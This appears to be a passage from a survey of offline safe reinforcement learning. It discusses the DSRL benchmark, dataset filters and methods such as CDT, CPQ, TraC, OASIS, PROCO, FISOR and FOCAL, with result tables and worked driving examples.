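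CDT is the only algorithm for which the procedure tests whether one policy can follow several limits. The test is fairly mild because no limit exceeds the highest cost recorded for its task, so CDT never has to extrapolate above the costs in the data. In the BulletSafetyGym task CarRun, the highest recorded cost is 40, which is also the loosest limit. Every trajectory in that dataset therefore meets this limit, and an algorithm could meet it by imitating any of them.

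The comparison also gives the algorithms help they would lack in practice. Liu and colleagues wanted to see each algorithm at its best, so they chose settings such as the learning rate and the strength of the safety penalty by running trial policies in the simulator. They acknowledge that researchers are still working out how to choose such settings without trials.

Trials can also influence which policy a paper reports. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which follows DSRL in using the final policy, objects to how an earlier method's developers obtained their results. They tested the policy every 20,000 steps during a million steps of training and reported the best version. In effect, they chose among 50 policies by trying them all, which would defeat the purpose of offline learning if the cars were real.

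### What the first algorithms scored

The 2024 journal version of DSRL compares seven baselines. BC-All imitates the whole dataset, while BC-Safe imitates only the trajectories that stay within the cost limit. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to offline algorithms that keep the policy close to the data. CPQ penalises unsafe and out-of-distribution actions, COptiDICE reweights the records, and CDT predicts actions from a target reward and a target cost. Each cell below gives the average normalised reward followed by the average normalised cost. The last column counts the tasks where the method's average cost was within the limit.

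| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |
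| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because later methods meet the limits on the tasks they report. For example, the method of Keswani and colleagues does so on 26 tasks under stricter limits of 10 and 5. But the figures do show how difficult the problem was for the first generation of algorithms. BC-Safe, the safest baseline, was also one of the simplest. It has no critic or multiplier, and it stayed within the limit on 31 tasks by copying trajectories that had done so. This lowered its reward, especially in MetaDrive. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this is because discarding the unsafe trajectories can reduce coverage and make the policy over-cautious.

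BC-Safe's failures are more informative about generalisation than its successes, because they show that a policy trained only on trajectories within the cost limit can still exceed it. Its average cost was over the limit on seven tasks, and on CarCircle2, in SafetyGymnasium, it was 3.38 times the limit. Small imitation errors that carry the policy into unfamiliar states would explain this, as would selecting trajectories that were safe by luck, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which was the cause.

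CDT earned more reward than BC-Safe in all three simulators and kept its average cost close to the limit. CPQ was the most erratic of the other methods. On CarButton2 it incurred 12.51 times the permitted cost. In MetaDrive it incurred almost no cost but earned less reward than the worst recorded trajectory. Liu and colleagues attribute such inconsistent results to inaccurate cost estimates.

The same kind of task can also be much harder in one simulator than in another. SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym both include a task in which a car drives in circles, and the definitions are almost identical. CDT's normalised cost was 1.73 and 2.53 on the two SafetyGymnasium versions but 0.95 on the BulletSafetyGym version. CPQ's was 2.29 and 2.69, compared with 0.33. The cost limits in SafetyGymnasium are twice as high, so they cannot explain the worse results. Liu and colleagues point to its longer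 episodes, which last up to 500 steps, compared with 300 in BulletSafetyGym. That would fit the theory that errors accumulate over time, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

### Thinning the data

DSRL's first filter keeps only a chosen percentage of the trajectories. Liu and colleagues trained the baselines on datasets of different sizes and plotted the average scores for BulletSafetyGym and SafetyGymnasium, without giving exact values. Most algorithms became safer with more data. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to dataset size, while CDT did well even with sparse data.

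This agrees with the theoretical results, in which the error shrinks as the number of records grows. But thinning is meant to reduce the amount of data, and may leave the kinds of behaviour in it much the same. If a tenth of the drives still includes slow, brisk and reckless ones, the algorithm still has examples of each kind, only fewer.

### Cutting out part of the plot

The second filter removes the trajectories within a chosen rectangle of the cost-reward plot. Liu and colleagues used it to make two versions of each dataset:

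- The *tempting* dataset lacks the trajectories in the 50–100 per cent band of reward returns within the 0–50 per cent band of cost returns. In other words, it lacks the low-cost trajectories with high rewards.
- The *low-reward* dataset lacks the trajectories in the 50–100 per cent band of reward returns within the 50–100 per cent band of cost returns. These are the high-cost trajectories with high rewards.

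In the driving example, the tempting dataset would contain the slow drive and the reckless drive, but not the brisk drive that had a cost of 4. To do well under a cost limit of 10, an algorithm would have to combine the speed of the reckless drive with the caution of the slow one, although no drive in the dataset has both. The low-reward dataset would contain the slow and brisk drives, but not the reckless one. Despite its name, it includes the best of the low-cost trajectories.

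In BulletSafetyGym, training on the tempting datasets usually led to high rewards and high costs, while training on the low-reward datasets tended to reduce costs. This reduction is unsurprising, since the low-reward datasets exclude the trajectories most likely to lead a policy over the cost limit. They therefore test whether an algorithm can still perform the task well, while the tempting datasets are the more demanding test of safety.

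Liu and colleagues again show these results only in graphs, but Yao and colleagues give exact values for tempting datasets they made for six BulletSafetyGym tasks. They define a tempting policy as one with a higher expected reward than the best policy that obeys the limit, so a tempting policy must exceed the limit. A tempting dataset comes from such policies and contains few safe trajectories.

With a limit of 20, plain imitation, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag were unsafe on all six tasks. CDT was safe on one task, and CPQ and COptiDICE on two each. Zheng and colleagues' FISOR was safe on five, but its normalised reward was below 0.5 on five of the six. Only Yao and colleagues' new method, which generates additional training data, was safe on every task. They also made some datasets without rewarding trajectories and others without trajectories of medium reward and medium cost, and report that most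 existing methods still failed to learn a safe policy.

Comparing results on the full and tempting datasets suggests that the missing trajectories affect CDT more than plain imitation. Over the same six tasks, CDT's average normalised cost was 0.93 on the full data and 2.44 on the tempting data. Much of that rise comes from DroneRun, where the cost rose from 0.79 to 7.56, but the average over the other five tasks also rose, from 0.96 to 1.41. Plain imitation's average cost was about 2.7 times the limit on both kinds of data, after converting its full-data scores to a limit of 20. This conversion is possible because plain imitation ignores the limit.

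One explanation is that CDT needs compliant, high-reward trajectories to imitate, and the tempting data contain few of them. Plain imitation doesn't select for such trajectories, so their scarcity affects it less. The comparison is rough because the results come from separate experiments and CDT's scores on the full data are averages over three limits.

The same filter could provide a better test of unfamiliar limits. Liu and colleagues suggest removing all trajectories within a range of costs. For example, a researcher could delete every trajectory with a cost between 15 and 25 and set the limit at 20. The algorithm would then have no examples with costs near the limit. The tempting and low-reward datasets do not have this gap, because each is made by removing only high-reward trajectories, which leaves others with similar costs.

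DSRL's third filter relabels up to 10 per cent of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. This tests sensitivity to outliers, which is a separate criterion from generalisation.

### What the filters leave alone

In the DSRL software, each task has a simulator and a dataset. An optional filter alters the dataset before training. It does not change the simulator, so the policy is tested with the same physics, rules for generating starting positions and cost function. For example, if a filter removes every drive that is both fast and careful, the car is still tested on the same kinds of road, with the same brakes and traffic.

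The test episodes can still contain arrangements that appear in no recorded trajectory, because SafetyGymnasium places the robot and its surroundings at random in many tasks, and MetaDrive varies the map and the surrounding vehicles. But the simulator generates these arrangements in the same way for the data and the tests, so most of them should resemble recorded ones. Rare hazards will also be rare in the tests. A hazard that occurs in one episode in a thousand has only about a 16 per cent chance of appearing in 180 test episodes.

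The filters also do not control which states are missing. They select trajectories by total cost and total reward, which do not identify the states a trajectory passed through. Removing the brisk and careful drives might remove all records of the hill, or none. If a policy then crashes on the hill, an experimenter cannot tell from its score whether the training data contained no records of the hill, only reckless drives over it, or good examples that the policy learned badly from. To separate these explanations, the experimenter would have to remove trajectories according to the states they visit.

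The nine MetaDrive tasks could also provide a simple test of how policies perform in new environments. Their states and actions have the same format, so a policy trained on easy roads with sparse traffic could drive on hard roads with dense traffic without technical changes. In the DSRL comparison, however, each policy drives only in the task that supplied its training data.

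## How can an algorithm learn a safe policy from sub-optimal data?

The simplest way to learn from records is imitation, also called *behaviour cloning*. The algorithm adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded states s and actions a

Neither reward nor cost appears in this sum, so a policy that imitates all the logs breaks the rules about as often as the logged drivers did. BC-Safe imitates only the trajectories within the cost limit, which wastes a lot of data. Suppose 35 of the 1,000 steps in a reckless drive are violations with a cost of 1 each. If the limit is 10, BC-Safe discards the whole drive, including 965 harmless steps, some of which may show how to drive quickly on an empty road.

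Imitating only safe records does not guarantee safety either, because the fitted policy can still give some probability to behaviour outside the safe dataset (*Safe-Support Q-Learning*, 2026). The difficulty grows when a task has several limits. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) set separate limits on leaving the permitted area, moving too fast and, in half of the tests, moving too slowly. BC-Safe imitated only the trajectories that met every limit, and its policies complied in 8 of 30 tests.

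### Joining parts of different drives

An algorithm can learn more from flawed trajectories by *stitching*, or combining good segments of different trajectories. Suppose the cost limit is 5, and the logs contain two drives that pass through the same junction at the same speed. Each cell shows reward, then cost.

| | Before the junction | After the junction | Whole drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 90 / 0 | 110 / 12 | 200 / 12 |
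| Drive B | 40 / 8 | 80 / 0 | 120 / 8 |
| A, then B | 90 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 170 / 0 |

Both recorded drives exceed the limit, so BC-Safe has nothing to imitate. A policy that follows drive A up to the junction and drive B after it would earn a reward of 170 with zero cost.

A critic can find this combination by bootstrapping. The dataset contains two actions at the junction, one followed by a reward of 110 and a cost of 12, the other by a reward of 80 and no cost. With a weight of λ on cost, the actions are worth 110 − 12λ and 80, so B's action is better once λ exceeds 2.5. The policy then chooses B's action at the junction, and the training target for the previous step uses that choice. This lowers the estimated future cost of A's opening from 12 to 0, and further updates carry the new estimate back to the start of the drive. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*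 (2025) calls this implicit stitching, and most earlier offline algorithms relied on it.

Stitching works only if the two drives share a state. If A reaches the junction at a much higher speed than B, B's gentle turn may no longer be possible. A critic that treats the two arrivals as the same will then underestimate the cost, and bootstrapping will spread that error too.

Sequence models such as CDT learn to continue recorded sequences without bootstrapping. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they are weaker at stitching because they may not reliably produce combinations that never occurred in their training data. Ni and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks with two or three limits. They removed every complete trajectory that met the limits, so no policy could succeed by copying one from start to finish. They scored each policy by its worst ratio of cost to limit. A version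 of CDT adapted to several limits complied on one task, with an average score of 1.52. Their own sequence model, CORMA, complied on all 12, with an average score of 0.97 and the same average reward.

CORMA uses a separate network for each limit to predict how much more reward the policy can earn within what remains of that limit. Another network weights these predictions according to the current state and combines them into one target reward, which the action model takes as input. Without the separate predictions, the same action model was unsafe on all 12 tasks, so a realistic reward target appears to matter a great deal.

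This is good evidence that a policy can be safer than every complete trajectory in its data. It is weaker evidence of stitching, because some of the remaining trajectories may have violated a limit only slightly. A policy that copied one of those a little more cautiously would pass the test without combining parts of different trajectories.

### When the best-rewarded trajectories are unsafe

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes a measure of how strongly a dataset favours unsafe behaviour. It compares the best trajectory on each side of the cost limit κ:

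PF(κ) = the highest reward return among trajectories with a cost of κ or less

IPF(κ) = the highest reward return among trajectories with a cost of κ or more

PF is the *Pareto frontier* and IPF the *inverse Pareto frontier*. A dataset is *ε-reducible* at κ if PF(κ) = IPF(κ) + ε, so ε is the reward of the best safe trajectory minus that of the best unsafe one. Take a dataset of five drives:

| Drive | Cost | Reward |
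|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 120 |
| Brisk | 4 | 180 |
| Clumsy | 15 | 140 |
| Hurried | 20 | 200 |
| Reckless | 35 | 230 |

With κ = 10, the most rewarding safe drive is the brisk one and the most rewarding unsafe drive is the reckless one, so ε = 180 − 230 = −50. An algorithm that maximises only reward will probably break the limit. Lowering κ to 3 makes the brisk drive unsafe, so ε falls to 120 − 230 = −110. If κ stays at 10 but the hurried and reckless drives are removed, the most rewarding unsafe drive is the clumsy one, and ε rises to 180 − 140 = 40. The problem then reduces to ordinary offline reinforcement learning, because the most rewarding drive is safe.

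The paper conjectures that the best safe policy becomes harder to find as ε gets smaller. It tests this by taking two BulletSafetyGym datasets, AntRun and DroneRun, and removing the trajectories that exceeded the cost limit and earned more reward than those exactly at it. This raised ε, as a share of the highest reward return, from −0.040 to 0.189 for AntRun and from −0.281 to 0.102 for DroneRun. Three methods that ignore cost were safer on average when trained on the filtered data. Their average normalised cost fell from 3.58 to 0.97 for Decision Transformer (the model that CDT extends), from 4.20 to 0.85 for BCQ and from 1.08 to 0.28 for BEAR. Two of the six individual results remained above the limit, the higher at 1.19.

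Deleting unsafe high-reward trajectories is therefore a crude safety method, at least when enough good, safe trajectories remain. The experiment gives only limited support for the conjecture, because the deletion also reduced the share of unsafe data, and that alone could have lowered the cost.

The paper acknowledges several limits of the concept. Values of ε are comparable only within one task. A few outliers, or episodes that were safe because of a lucky start, can raise PF and make a difficult dataset look easy. The measure also assumes that the learner can rarely beat the best safe trajectory in the data. Stitching can violate that assumption. In the junction example, no recorded drive has a cost of 5 or less, so PF(5) does not exist, yet the combined policy earns 170. The measure describes how hard it is to choose between complete trajectories but leaves out what an algorithm could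 gain by combining them.

### Learning from good and bad trajectories

BC-Safe does not use unsafe trajectories, although they show what to avoid. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) presents TraC, a method that keeps them as negative examples. TraC first divides the dataset into two sets. The *desirable* set contains the safe trajectories with the highest rewards, for example the top quarter in MetaDrive. The *undesirable* set contains every unsafe trajectory and, in SafetyGymnasium, also the lower-reward half of the safe ones.

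The policy begins by imitating the whole dataset, and TraC keeps a fixed copy of the result as a *reference policy*, π_ref. It then gives each trajectory a score:

ψ(τ) = α × the sum over all steps t of γᵗ log(π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ))

Here α is a scaling constant. The score is positive if the recorded actions have, on balance, become more probable than under the reference policy. A sigmoid function converts the score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable. Training raises this probability for desirable trajectories and lowers it for undesirable ones.

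If α = 0.2, γ = 1 and a trajectory has ten steps, a policy that makes every recorded action twice as probable as the reference policy did gets a score of 10 × 0.2 × log 2, or about 1.39, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.8. If the policy makes each action half as probable, the probability is 0.2. The sigmoid also provides stability. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so an algorithm that minimised it directly for bad actions could keep lowering it indefinitely. With the sigmoid, the gain from each further reduction shrinks towards zero.

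TraC stayed within the cost limit on 34 of DSRL's 38 tasks, compared with 31 for BC-Safe. Its largest advantage was in MetaDrive, where it earned a normalised reward of 0.53 against BC-Safe's 0.18 at almost the same cost. All four of TraC's failures were in SafetyGymnasium. On one, HalfCheetahVelocity, TraC incurred 2.5 times the permitted cost while BC-Safe incurred 0.54 times, so adding negative examples does not always make a policy safer.

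Gong and colleagues also trained TraC on only the desirable or only the undesirable trajectories. Training on undesirable trajectories alone usually led to very low rewards, and on the AntCircle task also to very high costs, because a policy can avoid the recorded mistakes by making different ones. Training on desirable trajectories alone gave fairly good results, and training on both sets gave the best.

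The initial imitation was more important. Without it, the average reward across BulletSafetyGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and the average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71 times the limit. Using a reference policy that gave every action the same probability barely affected seven of the eight tasks, but raised the cost on AntCircle from 0.98 to 4.73. TraC's performance seems to depend largely on starting with a policy that imitates the data reasonably well, which it then improves.

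TraC selects from the behaviour in the dataset and has no mechanism for stitching. It labels trajectories by their totals, so in the junction example it would mark both drives as undesirable, including A's faultless first half, and would have no desirable example. It also gives the same weight to a drive that exceeds the limit by 1 as to one that exceeds it by 25.

*OSIL* (2026) criticises an earlier imitation method for a similar assumption, that every high-reward trajectory is clearly low-cost or clearly high-cost. *OSIL* instead infers safety from a small set of trajectories known to be bad. *SafeMIL* (2025) also uses a few bad examples, such as cars running red lights, and many unlabelled drives. It needs no recorded rewards or costs. Both methods suit ordinary driving logs better than TraC does, because those logs rarely include a cost for each step.

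### Generating new training data

Yao and colleagues developed OASIS to address what they call the *safe dataset mismatch*, a problem that pessimism can make worse. A policy kept close to reckless drivers tends towards recklessness, and one kept close to timid drivers tends towards low rewards.

They first tried *reweighting*, in which the algorithm trains more often on trajectories with a better combination of reward and cost. This worked on a dataset that covered the full range of behaviour. It did not work well on a tempting dataset, because the trajectories it needed to emphasise were missing.

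OASIS therefore generates new data with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. OASIS adds noise in 20 stages to sequences of 32 recorded states and trains the network to reverse each stage. The network also receives each sequence's reward and cost, except in a random quarter of cases, so it learns to remove noise both with and without that information.

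To generate a sequence, OASIS starts with one recorded state followed by 31 random ones. It chooses a target cost to suit the limit, and a target reward. At each stage the network estimates the noise twice, once without the targets (u) and once with them (v). OASIS then removes

u + w(v − u)

The experiments use w = 2, which doubles the effect of the targets. The result is a sequence of states without actions. A second model infers which action would lead from each state to the next, and two others estimate the rewards and costs. BCQ-Lag then trains on the generated data.

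BCQ-Lag was also one of the baselines, trained on the original data. On the six tempting datasets, it incurred between 1.96 and 5.19 times the permitted cost with that data, and between 0.02 and 0.89 times with data from OASIS. Its reward fell on every task, with the largest drop on DroneRun, from 0.76 to 0.13. When an older type of generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, supplied the data, BCQ-Lag was safe on only one task, because that generator produced almost the same trajectories whatever the targets were.

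OASIS does not need to generate much data. On BallCircle, less than 2 per cent of the amount in the original dataset was enough. But training the generator took about four hours, on top of an hour and a half for the policy. Some of the average costs were also within the limit even though individual policies exceeded it. On CarCircle, the average across three training runs was 0.89 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.59, which is possible only if at least one run exceeded the limit.

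The theory behind OASIS bounds the excess cost by 2c_max/(1 − γ) times a sum of errors, which includes the generator's error, the error of the model that infers actions, and the policy's distance from the generated data. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a total error of 0.01 allows 2 units of excess cost. However, the proof assumes that for some choice of targets the generated states closely match those of the best safe policy, which may not hold if the original data are poor.

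The results show that OASIS can produce a much safer policy than the typical behaviour in its data, but not that it can do better than the best trajectories there. A tempting dataset still contains a few safe trajectories, and OASIS may succeed mainly by producing many variations on them. Ni and colleagues adapted OASIS to tasks with several limits, and it complied in 13 of 15 tests with two limits but only 1 of 15 with three. That would make sense if OASIS needs some fully compliant examples, though a third limit also makes the task harder.

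Generated sequences can also be physically impossible. If two consecutive states are too far apart for any action to connect them, the second model in OASIS will still infer one. *ASTRO* (2025), a method for offline learning without a cost limit, tries to prevent this. It chooses target states that the system can reach, predicts where the generated actions would lead, and uses any deviation to correct them.

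### Learning without recorded violations

The methods above learn from data that include violations, but real operators try to prevent violations. Suppose a human safety driver takes over when the car is ten metres from the stopped lorry and travelling at 20 metres per second. If the log ends there, its total cost is 0. The last recorded state broke no rule, but it was infeasible because no policy could have stopped the car in time. Such logs contain only zero costs, so they train a cost critic to predict zero.

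*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing information through a written description of the task and its safety constraint. Its method, PROCO, gives this description to a large language model, which writes a cost function that labels states as safe or unsafe. PROCO instructs the model to make the rule stricter than the real one, so the function might, for example, label everything within five metres of the lorry as unsafe. PROCO then tests the function on up to 100 recorded unsafe steps and on the safe data. The function should flag all of the unsafe steps but only a moderate share of the safe data. If it fails, the language model receives the results and tries again.

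PROCO also trains several *dynamics models*, networks that predict the next state from the present state and action. Starting from recorded states, it uses them to simulate short continuations, with some random variation in the actions, and keeps those that reach a state labelled unsafe. Let h(s) be positive if state s is unsafe, and zero or negative otherwise. A critic learns to estimate

V(s) = the highest value of h from s onwards, under the policy that keeps it lowest

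A positive V(s) means a violation is unavoidable. When the dynamics models disagree about a simulated step, the critic uses the most dangerous prediction. The strict cost function widens the danger zone, so the car enters it sooner. This keeps the simulations short and gives prediction errors less time to accumulate.

An existing algorithm then uses this critic to judge safety, but learns about rewards and actions only from the original data. Xue and colleagues tested PROCO with Zheng and colleagues' FISOR and with two other recent algorithms, CAPS and LSPC. They used 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks and removed all unsafe data, except for 100 steps per task that they kept to check the cost function.

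| Method | Average normalised reward | Average normalised cost | Safe tasks, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |

Imitation was unsafe on every task, although its training data contained no violations. This fits the safety driver example, since a policy that copies the approach to the lorry will reach the point where the human took over, but with no human there to intervene.

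PROCO made all three algorithms much safer but sacrificed much of their reward. With FISOR, its normalised reward was 0.03 or less on six tasks, so the robot achieved almost nothing there. It did better on HalfCheetahVelocity and AntVelocity, earning about half of the reference reward with zero cost. Xue and colleagues also defined safety leniently. Their stated aim is zero violations, but they counted an average cost of up to 10 as safe.

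PROCO's policies were less safe when Xue and colleagues left out the dynamics models, the request for a stricter rule or the checks on the cost function. They removed the two checks together, so it is unclear how much PROCO depends on the 100 unsafe steps, which an operator with no recorded violations would not have. Longer simulations made the policy less safe in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to predict. When they restored all the unsafe data, adding PROCO made FISOR safer but reduced its reward.

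PROCO uses its simulations to recognise danger. The policy still learns its actions from the records, not the simulations, but it has better information about which actions to avoid.

### When the needed segment is missing

In the junction example, stitching depends on drive B's careful second half. Suppose instead that every recorded driver speeds through the village after the junction. A critic must then extrapolate to estimate the cost of driving slowly there. TraC can make speeding less probable, but the logs contain no example of what to do instead.

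OASIS can still condition its generator on zero cost, and the generator may produce states that look like a slow drive through the village. However, the models that supply the actions, rewards and costs for those states were never trained on such a drive. PROCO might correctly predict that continuing past the junction leads to a violation. If the logs include drivers who stopped before the junction, the policy could copy them, which would be safe but would not get the car to its destination.

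The experiments do not show how well any of these methods would perform in this case. Yao and colleagues left some safe trajectories in their tempting datasets. Ni and colleagues removed every compliant trajectory, but they selected these by total cost, so careful segments could remain in trajectories that broke a limit elsewhere. Testing this case would require deleting every record of slow driving through the village, whichever trajectory it came from.

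## What keeps a policy safe in states the dataset does not contain?

Most offline safety methods deal only with unfamiliar actions in familiar states, such as braking hard just below the crest of a hill. Training uses states from the dataset, so the algorithm can compare any action the policy proposes in those states with the recorded ones. It cannot do this for an unfamiliar state, such as one with a lorry ahead, because that state never comes up in training.

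### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) introduced CPQ, one of the DSRL baselines. Methods such as BCQ-Lag keep the policy close to the data, but the policy can then exceed the cost limit if the data contain unsafe actions. CPQ drops the requirement to stay close and instead assigns a high cost to unfamiliar actions, so the cost limit rules them out along with the unsafe ones.

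CPQ first trains a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE) on the recorded actions. This network compresses an action, given its state, into a short code and reconstructs the action from the code. Training keeps the codes of recorded actions close to a standard bell curve, so CPQ counts an action as unfamiliar if its code deviates too far from that curve. While training the cost critic by bootstrapping, CPQ also pushes up the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions. It stops strengthening this push once those estimates exceed 1.5 times the limit κ.

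The reward critic then uses a modified target:

r + γ × 1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ] × Q_r(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the policy's action in the next state, and Q_c and Q_r are the cost and reward critics. The bracket equals 1 if the estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the limit κ is 10, a recorded step earns a reward of 2, and the policy would next steer onto the verge, with an estimated future reward of 60. The ordinary target would be 2 + 0.99 × 60 = 61.4. If CPQ has raised the cost estimate for the verge to 15, the bracket is 0 and the target is 2. The policy trains on the same filtered estimates, so it learns to avoid the verge and steps that lead there.

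Replacing a future reward with zero is a penalty only if rewards are never negative, as CPQ assumes. In a task where every step has a reward of −1, zero would be better than any real outcome.

CPQ uses its cost critic only as a yes-or-no filter because the artificial increase in estimated cost for unfamiliar actions spreads to similar familiar ones. Xu and colleagues tried balancing this distorted cost against reward with a Lagrange multiplier, but this did not work well. They tested the filter on three simulated robots, with motor torque as the cost and half the data from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ stayed within the cost limit and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. Its cost was sometimes lower than necessary because the detector also flagged some familiar actions as unfamiliar.

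CPQ did much worse when Zheng and colleagues tested it on 26 DSRL tasks, with cost limits of 10 in SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere. It was safe on 13 tasks, but on 12 of those its normalised reward was zero or less. On CarButton1 its cost was 40 times the limit.

CPQ raises costs only at recorded states. The CPQ paper says "we do not care about out-of-distribution states", because training never samples them. CPQ can therefore penalise an unusual manoeuvre below the crest, but not any action in front of the lorry.

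### Learning only from recorded actions

CPQ depends on a detector to tell familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. *In-sample learning* needs no detector, because it trains its critics only on recorded actions. An ordinary bootstrapping target uses Q(s′, π(s′)), the estimate for the policy's next action, even though that action may not be in the dataset. In-sample learning replaces it with V(s′), an estimate for the next state that a second network learns from the actions recorded there.

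For reward, V should reflect the best recorded action, and for danger, the safest. An ordinary average would reflect the typical action instead. *Expectile regression* moves the estimate towards one end by weighting errors unequally. For danger, the loss for each recorded action is

|ω − 1[Q > V]| × (Q − V)²

where Q is the action's estimated danger and the bracket equals 1 if Q is above V. With ω = 0.9, actions more dangerous than V have a weight of 0.1 and safer ones have a weight of 0.9, so the safer ones count nine times as much. As ω approaches 1, V approaches the lowest danger among the recorded actions. The technique comes from implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm without a safety cost, which uses the opposite weighting to favour high rewards.

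### States from which the car can still stop

Zheng and colleagues combined in-sample learning with *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a technique from control theory for finding the states from which a system can stay safe. Their method, FISOR, learns which states are feasible, meaning that some policy can avoid every future violation. FOCAL, a later method by Keswani and colleagues, takes over this part of FISOR. Let h(s) be −1 if state s is safe and 25 if it violates the constraint, the values used in FOCAL. The ideal measure of danger is

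V*(s) = the minimum over all policies of the highest h reached from s onwards

A state is feasible if V*(s) is zero or less. The gap between −1 and 25 leaves room for error on both sides of that boundary, whereas with a cumulative cost, a state would be feasible only if the cost were exactly zero. When Zheng and colleagues used a cumulative cost in FISOR instead, its average reward on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and its cost exceeded the limit on two of those tasks.

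The dataset does not show what every policy would do, so both methods approximate V* by bootstrapping. For a recorded step from s to s′, the *hazard critic* Q_h trains towards the target

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max(h(s), V(s′))

Suppose that the logs do include a stopped lorry, and that the car is one step from hitting it, where holding its speed causes a collision and braking avoids one. The present state is still safe, so h(s) = −1. With γ = 0.99, the targets are:

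- Holding speed: 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 25 = 24.74
- Braking: 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × (−1) = −1

The lower value is −1, so the state is feasible. If no logged driver braked there, V(s) can only be computed from holding speed, which gives 24.74, and the method wrongly classifies the state as infeasible. Bootstrapping spreads the error, since an earlier step that leads to this state receives a target of 24.48.

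The target n steps before an unavoidable violation is 26 × 0.99ⁿ − 1, which stays positive up to 324 steps ahead. If h were 1 for a violation instead of 25, the target would stay positive only up to 68 steps ahead. The larger value therefore gives an earlier warning, though some DSRL episodes last 1,000 steps.

### Three ways to misjudge a recorded or unrecorded state

Even if the logs include braking, the expectile can hide it. Suppose half of the logged drivers braked in front of the lorry and half held their speed. With ω = 0.9, which both FISOR and FOCAL use, the estimate is

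V(s) = 0.1 × 24.74 + 0.9 × (−1) = 1.57

The estimate is above zero, so the state counts as infeasible even though half of the drivers avoided the collision. Braking would have to make up more than about 73 per cent of the recorded actions for the estimate to reach zero. A higher ω would reduce this bias but make the estimate depend more on the few lowest values, which may be errors.

Chance has the opposite effect, because the critic fits an average over the outcomes that follow an action, and a rare disaster may barely change that average. Suppose a hidden lorry stands just over the crest on one drive in a hundred, and a car crossing at full speed then hits it immediately. The average target is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 24.74 = −0.74. This is negative, so the method classifies the crossing as feasible, even though it is designed for zero violations. The estimate becomes positive only if the chance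 of a collision exceeds 3.9 per cent.

The formula gives no target for a state that the dataset lacks, so the hazard critic's estimate there is only the network's extrapolation from other states. If the network responds to the unfamiliar lorry much as it does to an open road, the estimate will be close to −1 and the policy will pursue reward. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge only that a small dataset could hurt FISOR's performance. The danger is greatest if the data contain no violations, because every target is then −1 and every state appears feasible. This fits the PROCO experiments, in which FISOR was unsafe on every task when trained without unsafe data.

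### How FISOR uses feasibility

FISOR learns its policy by weighted imitation of the recorded actions. In a feasible state, it gives zero weight to actions that the hazard critic classifies as unsafe, and among the rest it gives more weight to those with higher expected reward. In an infeasible state, it ignores reward and gives the most weight to the least dangerous actions. The policy is a diffusion model, from which FISOR samples 16 actions at each step and executes the one with the lowest estimated hazard.

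FISOR kept its average cost within the limit on all 26 tasks in its paper, and none of the six methods it was compared with did so. It was designed for zero violations, but its cost was 0.00 on only seven tasks.

These results depended on training on infeasible states. When Zheng and colleagues gave those states zero weight, the policy exceeded the cost limit on five of six car-navigation tasks. On CarGoal2, its cost rose from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit. A policy that learns only from feasible states is not trained to escape danger after a mistake. FISOR provides that training, but only for dangerous states in the dataset.

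### FOCAL

Keswani and colleagues keep FISOR's division into feasible and infeasible states but train the policy differently. Weighted imitation puts an action's estimated advantage in the exponent of its weight, so errors in the estimate are magnified. An error that raises the exponent by 3 makes the weight about 20 times too large. Practical versions cap the weights, but then all actions at the cap get the same weight, even if some are better than others.

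FOCAL's policy is a CVAE, the type of network that CPQ uses as a detector. For each recorded action a, the network produces a reconstruction â, and FOCAL minimises one of two losses:

- In a feasible state: (a − â)² − λ_r Q_r(s, â)
- In an infeasible state: (a − â)² + λ_h Q_h(s, â)

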